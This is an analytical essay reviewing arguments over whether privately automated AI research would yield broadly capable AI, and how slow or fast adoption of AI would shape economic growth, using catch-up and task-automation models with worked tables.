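A leading laboratory that kept its best models private would free up chips for its own research, but its models would miss the experience of doing other people's work. That could be a serious loss if a model has to do a job to get good at it, because wide adoption would then help make models more capable as well as result from their capability. A laboratory that automated AI research privately might end up with systems that were excellent at AI research but ordinary at almost everything else.

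In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI may soon take over AI research. But he expects an isolated laboratory's models to keep scoring higher on its tests without learning to cure Alzheimer's disease, design better drones or run a large company. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

### No practice without customers

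Reed's premise is that getting good at most things takes practice. AI abilities are very uneven. Models could beat Stanford law graduates on the bar exam when they were nowhere near able to practise law, and they have kept losing at noughts and crosses. Reed thinks these abilities follow the training data, because abilities that came from one general intelligence should rise together. Reed points to Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI. Mechanize says each environment takes one engineer about a week and fixes one failure seen in a leading model.

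Reed then argues that laboratories have no record of most tasks being done. They have plenty of text about negotiation, but very little that records a negotiation step by step and how it turned out. Code is the main exception, because programs are text and the internet holds an enormous number of them. For most other work, he compares current training to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. A model can write convincing advice about a board game and still play it badly, because its training rewarded advice that looked good.

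One answer is that future AI will need less data. Reed replies that "sample efficiency", meaning how much a system learns from each example, doesn't help when there are no relevant examples. This is convincing for tasks that nobody has recorded, but many tasks have private records that the laboratory would need to get access to. A hospital, for example, has years of discharge notes and knows which patients came back.

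Simulated practice might fill the gap, but Reed doubts that automated researchers could tell whether it was working. Even in coding, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular benchmark. An AI that practised managing a simulated hospital could become very good at exploiting the simulation's mistakes. Reed also thinks some of the necessary information can't be simulated, and concludes that broad ability will have to come from deployment in the real economy.

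### Information that doesn't exist yet

Reed calls this last point Hayekian, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek argued in 1945 that a central planner can't run an economy efficiently because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025, *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*). Much of it is local, short-lived or hard to put into words.

Reed starts from a stronger premise, that for some tasks the information showing whether an attempt was any good does not exist until people respond to the attempt, for example by buying or refusing a product. If so, even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator could not supply that information beforehand. Reed calls this his more speculative reason for doubting simulation.

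AI could solve Hayek's problem without solving Reed's. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI turns scattered knowledge into data that a company can store and copy. A shopkeeper may once have been the only one who knew which customer liked peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now learn such things from its sales records. A laboratory could buy records like these, but they would show only how customers responded to what Walmart sold, not how those customers would respond to something nobody had ever offered them.

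The premise may not rule out a superhuman AI, though, because human managers can't see the market's response in advance either. Experienced managers still do better than beginners because some of what they learned from earlier products carries over to new ones. To be superhuman, an AI only has to guess better than they do. Records of past responses may be enough for that, even though the missing information limits how well anyone can do.

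### Three roles for deployment

Like Reed, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought AI would learn from use. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". He had found that a model could learn his preferences while they edited an essay together, but lost them when the session ended. He expected AI eventually to keep learning on the job, as people do. Copies could then work throughout the economy and pool what they learned, so that a single AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. Patel thought such a system might become superintelligent quite quickly, even if nobody improved its algorithms further.

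Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, suggested that the first thousand AI consultants might learn a great deal from their clients, the next thousand less, and the millionth perhaps almost nothing new. He also expected learning on the job to improve gradually over several years and rivals to copy each advance soon, so he doubted that the first laboratory to make progress would get far ahead.

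Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University take a third view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They separate the invention of new methods from the development of products, the decision to use those products, and the slower changes in organisations and laws that follow. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a close reading of their essay, explains that the earlier stages advance through feedback from the later ones. Narayanan writes in a set of slides that "adoption puts a speed limit on innovation." AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to show that each improvement worked on the road before they could collect the data for the next.

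Reed thinks deployment is necessary for broad ability, but doesn't say how long it must take. In 2025, Patel suggested that once AI can learn on the job, deployment could be enough to produce superintelligence, so rapid adoption would set off the explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor think deployment slows each round of progress, and expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

The need for feedback from users probably slows AI research the least, because a laboratory's own staff and AI agents use its research tools and can provide feedback within hours. Reed makes the same exception for coding and for some marketing, communications and legal work, where a laboratory can be its own customer. Waiting for feedback slows progress much more in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a sepsis prediction tool that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases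 in hospitals.

### Better algorithms without broader ability

Cunningham and colleagues use their split between narrow capability (for improving algorithms) and broad capability (for the wider economy) to show how an explosion in algorithms could leave most other abilities behind. Algorithmic progress accelerates on its own if:

effect of existing algorithms on new improvements + (effect of narrow capability on new improvements × effect of algorithms on narrow capability) > 1

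Each effect is an elasticity. Broad capability doesn't appear in the condition. For it to accelerate too, the condition needs one more term:

the same sum + change in passthrough > 1

Passthrough is the percentage rise in broad capability from a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms. The extra term is the percentage change in passthrough from each 1 per cent improvement. This term is zero if better algorithms keep helping with other work as much as they do now, and negative if they help less and less.

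Suppose AI does all the research and the sum is 1.39, as Chan and colleagues' average estimates imply. Passthrough starts at 1 and falls by half a per cent for every 1 per cent improvement in algorithms. The total for broad capability is then 0.89, below the threshold. Relative to a starting level of 1, the model gives:

| Doublings of algorithmic efficiency | Pace of algorithmic progress | Growth rate of broad capability | Level of broad capability |
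|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 0.68 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.47 | 6.9 |

After ten doublings, the algorithms are about a thousand times as efficient as at the start and are improving 15 times as fast. Broad capability has risen sevenfold and is growing at less than half its original rate. It would never exceed 7.4 times its starting level, no matter how many more doublings followed.

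The figure of half a per cent is only an illustration. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that passthrough could fall because of a shortage of data on practical tasks, which is much the same as Reed's argument. But their best guess is that passthrough for AI capability in general stays roughly constant, because capability scores have risen steadily with training compute over many orders of magnitude. This is only weak evidence against Reed, because the scores come from benchmarks, which Reed considers poor proxies for real work, and because laboratories were adding data as well as compute over the same period.

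Patel's broadly deployed explosion also fits into this framework, as an economic loop in which higher output improves AI by generating more data. If data accumulate in proportion to output, this loop can accelerate by itself when:

effect of capability on output × effect of data on capability > 1

If 1 per cent more data raised capability by only 0.2 per cent, a 1 per cent rise in capability would have to raise output by more than 5 per cent for the loop to sustain itself. Diminishing returns like those Patel expects from the millionth consultant make that hard to keep up. The loop could still add a lot to progress from other sources.

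### Other ways to get the experience

A laboratory might be able to build an AI that learns extremely quickly and let it pick up each job when it starts, as a capable new employee does, instead of teaching it every job in advance. The AI would still have to gain some skills through real work, but that might take days instead of decades.

Reed objects that an isolated laboratory couldn't tell which of two learning methods was better without a varied set of real problems to try them on. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, suggests tests that need no customers, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or whether an AI trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Unfamiliar games seem a fair test of how fast a system learns, but they give quick, clear scores, whereas a new hospital manager may wait a year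 to find out whether a decision was right.

In replies to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that AI research could solve the problem of learning on the job. Kokotajlo expected automated research to speed up progress enough that a method that seemed likely in 2032 would arrive years earlier. Greenblatt said that current systems are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he considered both differences of degree.

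Greenblatt also estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and that training runs would soon use 10²⁷. That is enough for more than 3,000 lifetimes of learning, so an AI that learned as much from the same amount of computation as the best humans do could become vastly superhuman almost at once. But computation doesn't supply the experiences to learn from, so this is an answer to Reed only if an AI can learn each job from a few examples.

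Ability might also transfer from tasks that a computer can check to tasks that it can't. Patel points out that researchers invented the transformer for translation, then found it also worked well for predicting text and generating images. This shows that a method can transfer, but not that a skill can, because the image generators still had to learn from images. Reasoning models are a better example, since laboratories first developed them on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and people now use them in many other fields. Reed doubts that this kind of training transfers very far, and says laboratories would have demonstrated it by now if it did.

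Reed cites evidence that better data has improved training efficiency more than better algorithms have, and takes this as a reason to doubt large gains in sample efficiency. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and also found that data explained more of the progress. But most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and synthetic text. AI researchers did this work without being experts in other subjects, so Patel expects AI to be able to do it too. This is a good reply where useful text already exists, but filtering can't produce a record of work that nobody wrote down.

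Finally, a laboratory could pay for the experience it lacks. Laboratories already pay doctors, academics and other experts billions of dollars to write questions and demonstrate their reasoning. Reed acknowledges that a company such as Anthropic could go further by building factories and paying the workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, but he thinks the intelligence explosion would still depend on the pace and cost of activity in the real economy.

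If Patel is right that the first thousand consultants learn most of what there is to learn, a laboratory could get much of the benefit by placing a few hundred AI workers in each of many professions, which is far short of wide deployment. Reed, crediting Herbie Bradley, notes that this might not be enough, because the tasks in an economy may change as AI spreads through it and experience from a small trial would go out of date. Even so, the argument better supports the claim that AI needs some contact with real work than the claim that it needs wide deployment.

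### Proofs need no customers

The most striking evidence from 2026 comes from mathematics. Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that in 2024 AI could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. In 2025 it reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize, in 88 hours, and AI has settled hundreds of other important questions.

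AI didn't need to be deployed in the economy to do this. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language, so a system can practise on huge numbers of problems inside the laboratory. No one had a record of how to solve these particular problems, so the results are evidence against the idea that AI can only repeat what people have shown it, at least where a reliable check can replace examples.

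AI's results in mathematics are much weaker evidence about work that a computer can't check. Patel quotes Ord's view that, even within mathematics, there is very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or find deep new areas to study. Patel thinks this matters less in AI research, because a laboratory doesn't need a beautiful theory, only a recipe that measurably trains a better model. Progress in mathematics is therefore good evidence that the narrow loop could become very strong. But it can't settle the disagreement about breadth, because both sides would expect rapid progress in a subject with such clear answers. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to include much of mathematics and coding.

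### Choosing experiments and choosing questions

Research also takes judgement, which people usually acquire through years of experience. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of that judgement, taste, on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model chose experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, ran the experiments. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used their best attempt on each problem as the standard. A model that matched the expert's score with half the experimental compute counted as having twice the taste.

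Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 2.3 times the expert standard (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37) and about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt. On this measure, the leading models have doubled their efficiency about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The models have got much quicker at reaching an expert's result, but their final scores are still improving at the old pace.

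This is evidence that AI can acquire a kind of judgement that once seemed to require long experience. But Sherburn gave the models the problems, and each came with a score, so the test doesn't show whether AI can decide which problems are worth solving or recognise success when nobody has defined it.

Other tests suggest that this is harder for AI. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers largely agreed. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better political economy studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better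 questions.

These results don't prove that questions will remain a weak point for AI. Baig and colleagues score a model by its agreement with people, so a model that was right where the researchers were wrong would score lower. People could also keep choosing the problems while AI did the rest. Narayanan expects a similar division of work, in which AI takes over any task that people can specify and humans do the work in between that is hard to formalise. Human work would then be a bottleneck inside the laboratory as well as outside it.

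### Patel's change of mind

Patel's forecasts have changed a lot. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. In December 2025 he found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher could discover how to build human-level AI while lacking a child's basic learning abilities. By November 2026 he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He now expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

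Patel's reasons are mostly about research. He was impressed by the results in mathematics and by METR's finding that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic. He also cites OpenAI's figures showing that the heaviest tenth of AI users among its researchers increased their use of coding agents from around $1,000 a day to over $7,000 during the summer of 2026. He had been sceptical because AI couldn't learn an ordinary job from experience, and none of this evidence shows it doing so. He still says that AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor.

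Patel argues from recent progress that narrow AI systems could lead to broadly capable ones. GPT-6 is still uneven, but it is better than GPT-3 at practically everything. If automated research produced that much progress in a single year, Patel thinks the resulting systems would be about as generally capable as people and would soon overtake them.

This is a reasonable argument, since models have improved across many tasks so far. But algorithms were only part of the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6. Laboratories also bought expert demonstrations, built practice environments for office software and watched customers use their products. To compress that progress into one year, they would have to speed up these activities too, or find research methods that make them unnecessary. Patel is betting that they can find such methods, while Reed argues that they can't for most kinds of work.

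Well-informed people still disagree after seeing the same results. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, predicts that models will become superhuman at engineering for large AI systems within a few years, which will make experiments far easier but won't dramatically change the nature of the models. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel (2026) published on 27 November, Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50 per cent, while the researcher Ege Erdil put it at around 20 per cent.

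A laboratory could test the disputed step directly by keeping all records of some occupation, such as video editing, out of its training data and having professional editors judge each new model's work. If the models improved at editing nearly as fast as at coding, Reed's argument would be seriously weakened. If they improved only after the laboratory bought editors' project files or deployed the models in a studio, algorithms alone would not be enough for broad superintelligence.

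## How would slow adoption change economic growth after a jump in AI capability?

Even after a laboratory starts selling AI with broad abilities, economic output will rise only as hospitals, factories and offices learn to use it. How much this delay affects growth depends on whether the AI keeps improving in the meantime, and on whether the people improving it need the revenue from adoption.

### A single jump

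Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, separated the technology that firms actually use from the technology they would use if new techniques spread instantly. The further practice falls behind, the faster it improves. In logarithmic form, their model becomes:

growth rate of P = h · ln(F/P)

P is actual productivity, F is the frontier (productivity with full use of the best available technology), and h is the speed of adoption. If h is 0.1, the economy closes roughly a tenth of the remaining gap between P and F each year.

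Suppose AI suddenly doubles F, which then stays constant. The log gap is ln 2, or about 0.69. If h is 0.1, adoption initially adds about 7 percentage points to annual growth, and half the gap closes in 7 years. If h is 0.5, it initially adds about 35 points, and half the gap closes in 1.4 years.

| Years after the jump | Extra growth, h = 0.1 | Productivity, h = 0.1 | Extra growth, h = 0.5 | Productivity, h = 0.5 |
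|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 points | 1.00 | 34.7 points | 1.00 |
| 1 | 6.3 points | 1.07 | 21.0 points | 1.31 |
| 5 | 4.2 points | 1.31 | 2.8 points | 1.89 |
| 10 | 2.5 points | 1.55 | 0.2 points | 1.99 |
| 20 | 0.9 points | 1.82 | 0.0 points | 2.00 |

Productivity eventually doubles in both cases. The slow economy loses only the extra output that faster adoption would have produced in the meantime, and by year five it is growing faster than the fast one because it has more left to adopt. Growth in a single year is therefore a poor measure of the size of the jump. Seven extra percentage points of growth could come from a doubling of the frontier with h at 0.1, or from a 15 per cent rise with h at 0.5.

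The logarithm is only one way to measure the gap. Nelson and Phelps divided it by current productivity, (F − P)/P, so a distant frontier pulls very hard. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compared this with a "logistic" version that divides it by the frontier, (F − P)/F. With h at 0.1, the three versions predict the following extra growth just after a jump:

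| Rise in the frontier | Nelson and Phelps | Logarithmic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 10 points | 7 points | 5 points |
| Tenfold | 90 points | 23 points | 9 points |

The choice makes little difference for small jumps but a very large one for the jumps that people worry about with AI. A large gap could speed up adoption because firms have more to gain, or slow it if the new technology is too different from what firms know how to use. Benhabib and Spiegel's data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 favoured the logistic version, in which a large gap slows adoption. Their estimates implied that 27 countries had too little schooling in 1960 to keep up with productivity growth in the United States, and 22 of them did fall further behind. Poor countries catching up with rich ones are an imperfect guide to how hospitals would adopt AI, but the result is a reason to distrust the 90-point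 figure.

All three versions also put the fastest growth on the first day, but new technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last users join. The economist Zvi Griliches found this pattern in the 1950s for hybrid corn in the American Midwest.

Suppose adoption takes 20 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of eventual users, and log productivity rises in step with it. A doubling of the frontier then adds 0.7 percentage points to annual growth when 5 per cent have adopted, and 3.8 points about 13 years later, when half have. Someone who saw only the growth figures might conclude that AI had been improving faster and faster for more than a decade, even though it hadn't improved since the original jump.

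### A frontier that keeps moving

Nelson and Phelps also considered a simpler case, in which practice follows the frontier after a fixed lag. If the frontier grows by 2 per cent a year and the lag is ten years, productivity in practice is 18 per cent below the frontier but still grows by 2 per cent a year. Slow adoption lowers the level of output but not its growth rate. The loss is much bigger when the frontier grows faster, and at 20 per cent a year the same lag leaves practice 84 per cent below the frontier.

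If the frontier accelerates, a fixed adoption lag lowers current growth, because the economy is still growing at the frontier's slower rate from some years ago. The next table uses a five-year lag. The frontier grows by 2 per cent a year until year 0, after which its growth rate doubles every two years.

| Year | Growth of the frontier | Growth in practice | Frontier relative to practice |
|---|---|---|---|
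| 0 | 2% | 2% | 1.1 times |
| 5 | 11% | 2% | 1.3 times |
| 10 | 64% | 11% | 4.6 times |

For the first five years, the growth statistics look normal. By year ten, actual growth is very fast by historical standards, but the gap has also become very large. In this example, the lag affects only output, not a laboratory's use of its own advances.

A fixed lag is too rigid, as Nelson and Phelps thought, because firms should adopt sooner when the new technology is more profitable. In the logarithmic model, faster growth at the frontier widens the gap between the frontier and the technology in use, which speeds up adoption. If the frontier grows steadily, technology in use eventually grows at the same rate, with a lag of 1/h years. With h at 0.1, the lag is ten years whether the frontier grows by 2 per cent or 30 per cent a year.

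In the logistic version, adoption can never add more than h to growth. If h is 0.1 and the frontier grows by 30 per cent a year, adoption alone would add at most 10 percentage points, and the technology in use would fall further behind the frontier every year. Slow adoption would then limit growth for as long as the frontier kept up that pace. Whether slow adoption limits growth or only delays it therefore depends on whether firms that are far behind can speed up their adoption.

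### When output pays for the next jump

In the examples so far, frontier AI advances independently of the rest of the economy. If progress instead depends on money from adoption, slow adoption delays the next advance as well as the benefits of the last one.

Davidson and colleagues call the links between research sectors an innovation network. Better software, for example, produces AI workers that can help design chips, and better chips let the economy run more AI workers. This technological loop runs alongside an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research.

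In a summary for general readers in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write that explosive growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising, requires each dollar the economy spends on running AI to eventually return more than a dollar of output. To check this condition, they need to know labour's share of income, how quickly returns to research diminish in each technology sector, and the share of tasks AI has taken over in each sector.

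A much simpler model with one sector shows why AI might not have to take over everything. Machines, including chips, earn a third of income and workers earn the rest. AI takes over a share *a* of workers' tasks, both in production and in research. One per cent more machines then eventually raises output by:

1/3 + (2/3) · a + q · a per cent

The first term is what machines already contributed, and the second is what they add by doing workers' tasks in production. The third comes from research, where q is the percentage gain in productivity from 1 per cent more research effort. Growth is explosive if the total is above 1, because the extra output then allows a more than proportional increase in machines.

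If research contributes nothing (q = 0), the total reaches 1 only when AI does every task. Growth is then exponential, though it could be very fast. The threshold for explosive growth is 40 per cent of tasks if q is 1 and 13 per cent if q is 4.5.

Davidson and colleagues also find a threshold for explosive growth of 13 per cent when AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector, though their model is much more detailed. The threshold is low partly because returns to research have diminished much more slowly in computer hardware than in other sectors. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much towards explosive growth as automating one in final goods production. Automating 8 per cent of tasks is enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate, and automating just five percentage points more makes growth explosive.

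Davidson and colleagues calculate a six-year path to a singularity, assuming that AI does all software research and 5 per cent of tasks elsewhere. They call the calculation back-of-the-envelope and leave bottlenecks out of it. They also warn that an explosion could take many decades if the feedback is only just strong enough to cause one. Any fixed minimum delay in the feedback loop rules out infinite growth, so the six-year figure is better read as a sign of strong feedback than as a predicted date.

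In this kind of model, slow adoption lowers the share of tasks that are automated. A task that AI could do but people still do adds nothing to the feedback, so the 5 per cent in the simulation must refer to tasks that AI has actually taken over.

Suppose AI could suddenly do 20 per cent of the tasks in every sector, and firms adopted it as in the catch-up model, handing over the remaining tasks within its ability at a rate h. If h were 0.1, AI would be doing 5 per cent of all tasks after about three years and 13 per cent after ten and a half. If h were 0.5, it would reach those levels after seven months and two years. In this example, slow adoption delays the explosion but doesn't raise the threshold for it.

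The effect also depends on which firms are slow to adopt AI. Only a few companies design the most advanced chips, but tasks in hardware research matter so much more to the loop that a delay at those companies could slow it more than a much wider delay among hospitals. Even if those companies adopted AI quickly, building the chips would still take time.

Investors can also fund AI progress before adoption brings in enough revenue to pay for it. Davidson and colleagues cite figures from Epoch AI showing that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. It has therefore more than tripled each year, growing far faster than world output. So far, slow adoption hasn't stopped investors from funding the laboratories. It could if they lost patience, which would be more likely with bigger data centres because these need more revenue to justify their cost.

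A laboratory's progress may not be enough to transform the economy. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise growth by itself. Automating research would speed up that transformation but might not cause it alone.

### Tasks that AI can't take over

Davidson and colleagues' 13 per cent threshold depends on their assumption that a large enough supply of the tasks AI can do makes up for slow growth in the tasks only people can do. If it doesn't, the human tasks could hold back growth even after AI had automated most others, as the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2019. They also showed that growth could still explode if AI completely automated the production of both goods and ideas.

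Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much output would rise if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of GDP that currently goes to the tasks at which AI becomes infinitely productive, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, so if AI became infinitely productive at half of the work people do, s would be one third and output would rise by just under a fifth.

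If AI read every scan instantly and wrote every discharge note for free, a hospital could treat some more patients, but it would soon run short of nurses, surgeons and beds. How much output rises depends heavily on σ, which measures how easily some tasks can substitute for others. The same automation would raise output by 50 per cent with σ at 0.5 and more than triple it with σ at 0.75. With σ at 1, the value that Davidson and colleagues assume, output would become infinite.

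Slow adoption delays the gain from AI, whereas weak links limit its size. Suppose one economy adopts AI instantly, but weak links limit its productivity gain to 20%. Another adopts AI slowly, with h at 0.1, but can eventually double its productivity. The second economy overtakes the first in about three years. Training and simpler regulation could help the second economy, but they would do little for the first, which needs AI or robots that can do the remaining tasks.

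Slow adoption and weak links can both make growth disappointing, so national growth figures can't easily distinguish them. Data on firms that have already reorganised around AI would be more informative. If those firms were producing far more than similar firms that hadn't reorganised, slow adoption would be the more likely explanation for weak growth overall. If they had gained little, weak links would be the more likely explanation.

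The distinction is less sharp over longer periods, because today's weak link may be something AI can do in ten years. Jones and Tonetti think most past growth came from moving tasks from people, who improved slowly, to machines, which improved quickly. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87 per cent of their productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, even if machines had kept improving.

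This estimate relies on data from ChatGPT. Jones and Tonetti asked it to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, which they call a "heroic measurement". In their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at individual tasks. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate two scenarios. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern of automation. Growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would be without the acceleration. The long-run growth rate is 19 per cent a year, but the economy approaches it so slowly that it has little effect this century. In the second scenario, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, and growth passes 6 per cent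 by 2030, approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060.

Economic growth doesn't become infinite if people always have to do some essential tasks. If AI became infinitely productive at 95 per cent of tasks but could never do the other 5 per cent, output would rise about 3.6-fold, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people got better at the remaining tasks. In the slower of the two simulations, about 75 years pass before anyone could tell from the growth figures whether such tasks existed.

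Some people think even the faster simulation is too slow. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, expecting automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti consider. Much of this disagreement is about how soon AI will be able to do the remaining tasks, and the history of tractors and computers can't tell us that. Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks are important but find that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

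AI could pose serious dangers even if it raised growth only modestly. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its risks sooner, because someone can do great harm by damaging a single link. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering might add little to GDP, but a criminal could use it to hack the financial system.

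### How long adoption has taken

New technologies have usually taken decades to spread around the world. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, and found an average lag of 41 years. The lag fell from 50 years for pre-1950 technologies to 15 years for post-2000 ones.

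These lags measure when a technology arrives in a country, not when most people there use it. Fink and colleagues find that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted only about half as intensively as advanced economies do. But the average lags include many poor countries, so they probably overstate the wait in the countries where AI companies sell most of their products.

*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) found that countries converge in their use of a typical technology at an average rate of 4 per cent a year. If h were that low, an economy would need about 17 years to close half the gap after a jump. Convergence has been three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

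Adoption can be slow in a rich country too. Devine (1983) traced the change from steam to electricity in American factories. Steam engines still supplied about 80 per cent of the power for driving machinery around 1900. By 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor, electric motors supplied about 78 per cent. In the catch-up model, this pace corresponds to an h of about 0.03.

The economic historian Paul David, quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, explained the delay by noting that factories built for steam and water power still worked, so replacing them wasn't profitable. David and Wright argue in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that the productivity gains that finally came in the 1920s depended on new ways of organising factories as well as on the technology.

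AI adoption may face similar obstacles. A hospital can use AI without rebuilding, but it may have an old records system, long contracts with suppliers, and job descriptions that assume a person does each step. A new company has none of these, so it can organise itself around AI from the start. If such companies take customers from older ones, AI could spread faster than the older companies change. Winning customers would be easier in accounting than in hospital care, where a new company needs buildings, licences and patients' trust.

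### Would AI spread faster?

Because AI is delivered over existing networks, a firm can start using it without building a new kind of factory. AI can also spread extremely fast under the right conditions. Its share of Anthropic's approved code rose from a few per cent to more than 80 per cent in 16 months. In the catch-up model, that rise corresponds to an h of about 1.2, roughly 35 times the figure for electric motors.

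The comparison overstates how quickly most organizations would adopt AI. Much of the increase probably happened because the models got better, not because the staff caught up with what older models could already do. Anthropic's engineers are also experts on the product, and they don't need a regulator's permission to let it write code. A hospital is unlikely to adopt AI that quickly, but Anthropic's experience shows that adoption doesn't have to take decades when the work is already digital and the users want the tool.

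AI might also help people adopt it. Nelson and Phelps thought adoption depended on education, because educated managers could judge which new techniques were worth using. American farmers with more schooling tended to adopt innovations earlier, while those with less were wise to wait until their neighbours had tried them. AI could provide some of the same help as education by comparing products for a hospital manager, estimating savings and explaining the risks. It could then write software to connect the new system to the old records, and train the staff on the new system.

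This would make h rise as AI improved. Suppose the frontier doubles, and h starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.1 each year afterwards. Half the gap then closes in just under three years, instead of the seven it would take if h stayed at 0.1. The extra growth rises from 7 percentage points to a peak of 14 after about two years, then falls as firms have less left to adopt.

Some steps would still be hard to speed up. AI could write a hospital's application to the regulator in minutes, but it couldn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for a year. Managers may also hesitate to trust an AI's advice about buying AI. The 15-year average lag for technologies from after 2000 includes digital ones, so being digital hasn't been enough to make a technology spread everywhere within a few years. Unlike earlier digital technologies, though, AI could do some of the work of adoption itself.

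If h varies this much, AI will first transform the industries that can adopt it quickly, and these may be too small to affect total output much. Software makes up only about 2 per cent of American GDP. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, with σ at 0.3, infinite productivity in all the tasks that software now performs would raise GDP by less than 1 per cent. AI could therefore radically change programming while leaving national productivity almost unchanged, at least until better software sped up work elsewhere.

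Economists' forecasts of AI's effect on growth have often been low. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his assumptions and estimated 0.7 points. In the catch-up model with h at 0.1, raising the frontier by about 1 and 7 per cent respectively would initially produce these effects. Such forecasts assume a small jump as well as gradual adoption, so they aren't much of a guide to growth after an intelligence explosion.
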